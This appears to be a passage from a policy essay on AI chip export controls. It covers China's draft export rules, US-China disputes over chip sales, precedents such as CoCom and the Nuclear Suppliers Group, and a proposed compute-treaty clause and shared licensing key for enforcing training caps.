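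China is preparing to withhold AI as well. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign users' access through websites and apps. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. These exemptions make it a mild threat for now, but a final list would give Beijing something to trade.

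Beijing regards the American controls as an attempt to hold it back. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow 2026) describes its protest in July against the bills in Congress. Washington has made this view easy to defend. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, a payment that does not reduce any danger the chips pose. BIS has also twice suspended the affiliates rule while trade talks continued. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi. If access to chips depends on the latest summit, other governments can't tell what conduct would earn it.

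### Whether a multilateral body could withhold chips

Governments have jointly restricted exports before. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran CoCom, a committee that listed goods they wouldn't sell to the Soviet bloc. An exception needed unanimous consent, so one member could block another's sale. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, one member can block a new control but not a sale. CoCom's members could agree to the stronger rule because they shared an enemy.

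The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer model for a compute treaty, because its main condition is about the buyer's conduct. Since 1992 its members have agreed to sell nuclear fuel and reactors to states not recognised as nuclear powers only if those states accept international inspection of all their nuclear material. In 2008, however, the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which doesn't allow full inspection. China kept supplying reactors to Pakistan, which doesn't allow it either, and said an old agreement covered them.

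A compute treaty could tie the suppliers' hands in advance:

If the technical body reports that a state has exceeded the training cap or barred inspectors, each party cuts off that state's access to rented compute within two days and suspends exports of AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chip-making equipment to it within ten days. Sales resume when the body reports that the state complies.

The treaty body would decide the facts, and national officials would refuse licences under their own law. Non-members that met the same conditions as members could keep trading, as under the Montreal Protocol. Suppliers would need a fund to share the losses, since ASML and Nvidia would lose far more than companies in most member states.

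The clause fails if the violator is the United States. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle cut off most of its new AI chips, but Taiwan relies on American weapons, South Korea on American troops, and the Dutch company ASML on light sources made in San Diego. China would see that the penalty could be used against it but not against the United States. It might still sign in exchange for chips it can't get now.

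A jointly held licensing key would be more even-handed, because new chips in American data centres would also stop working if enough holders refused to renew their licences. Washington would have to give up its most effective tool against China and accept that the same tool could be used against the United States. As a smaller first step, the five supplier governments could publish common conditions for selling large clusters, such as declaring each site and allowing unannounced inspections, and apply them to their own companies too.
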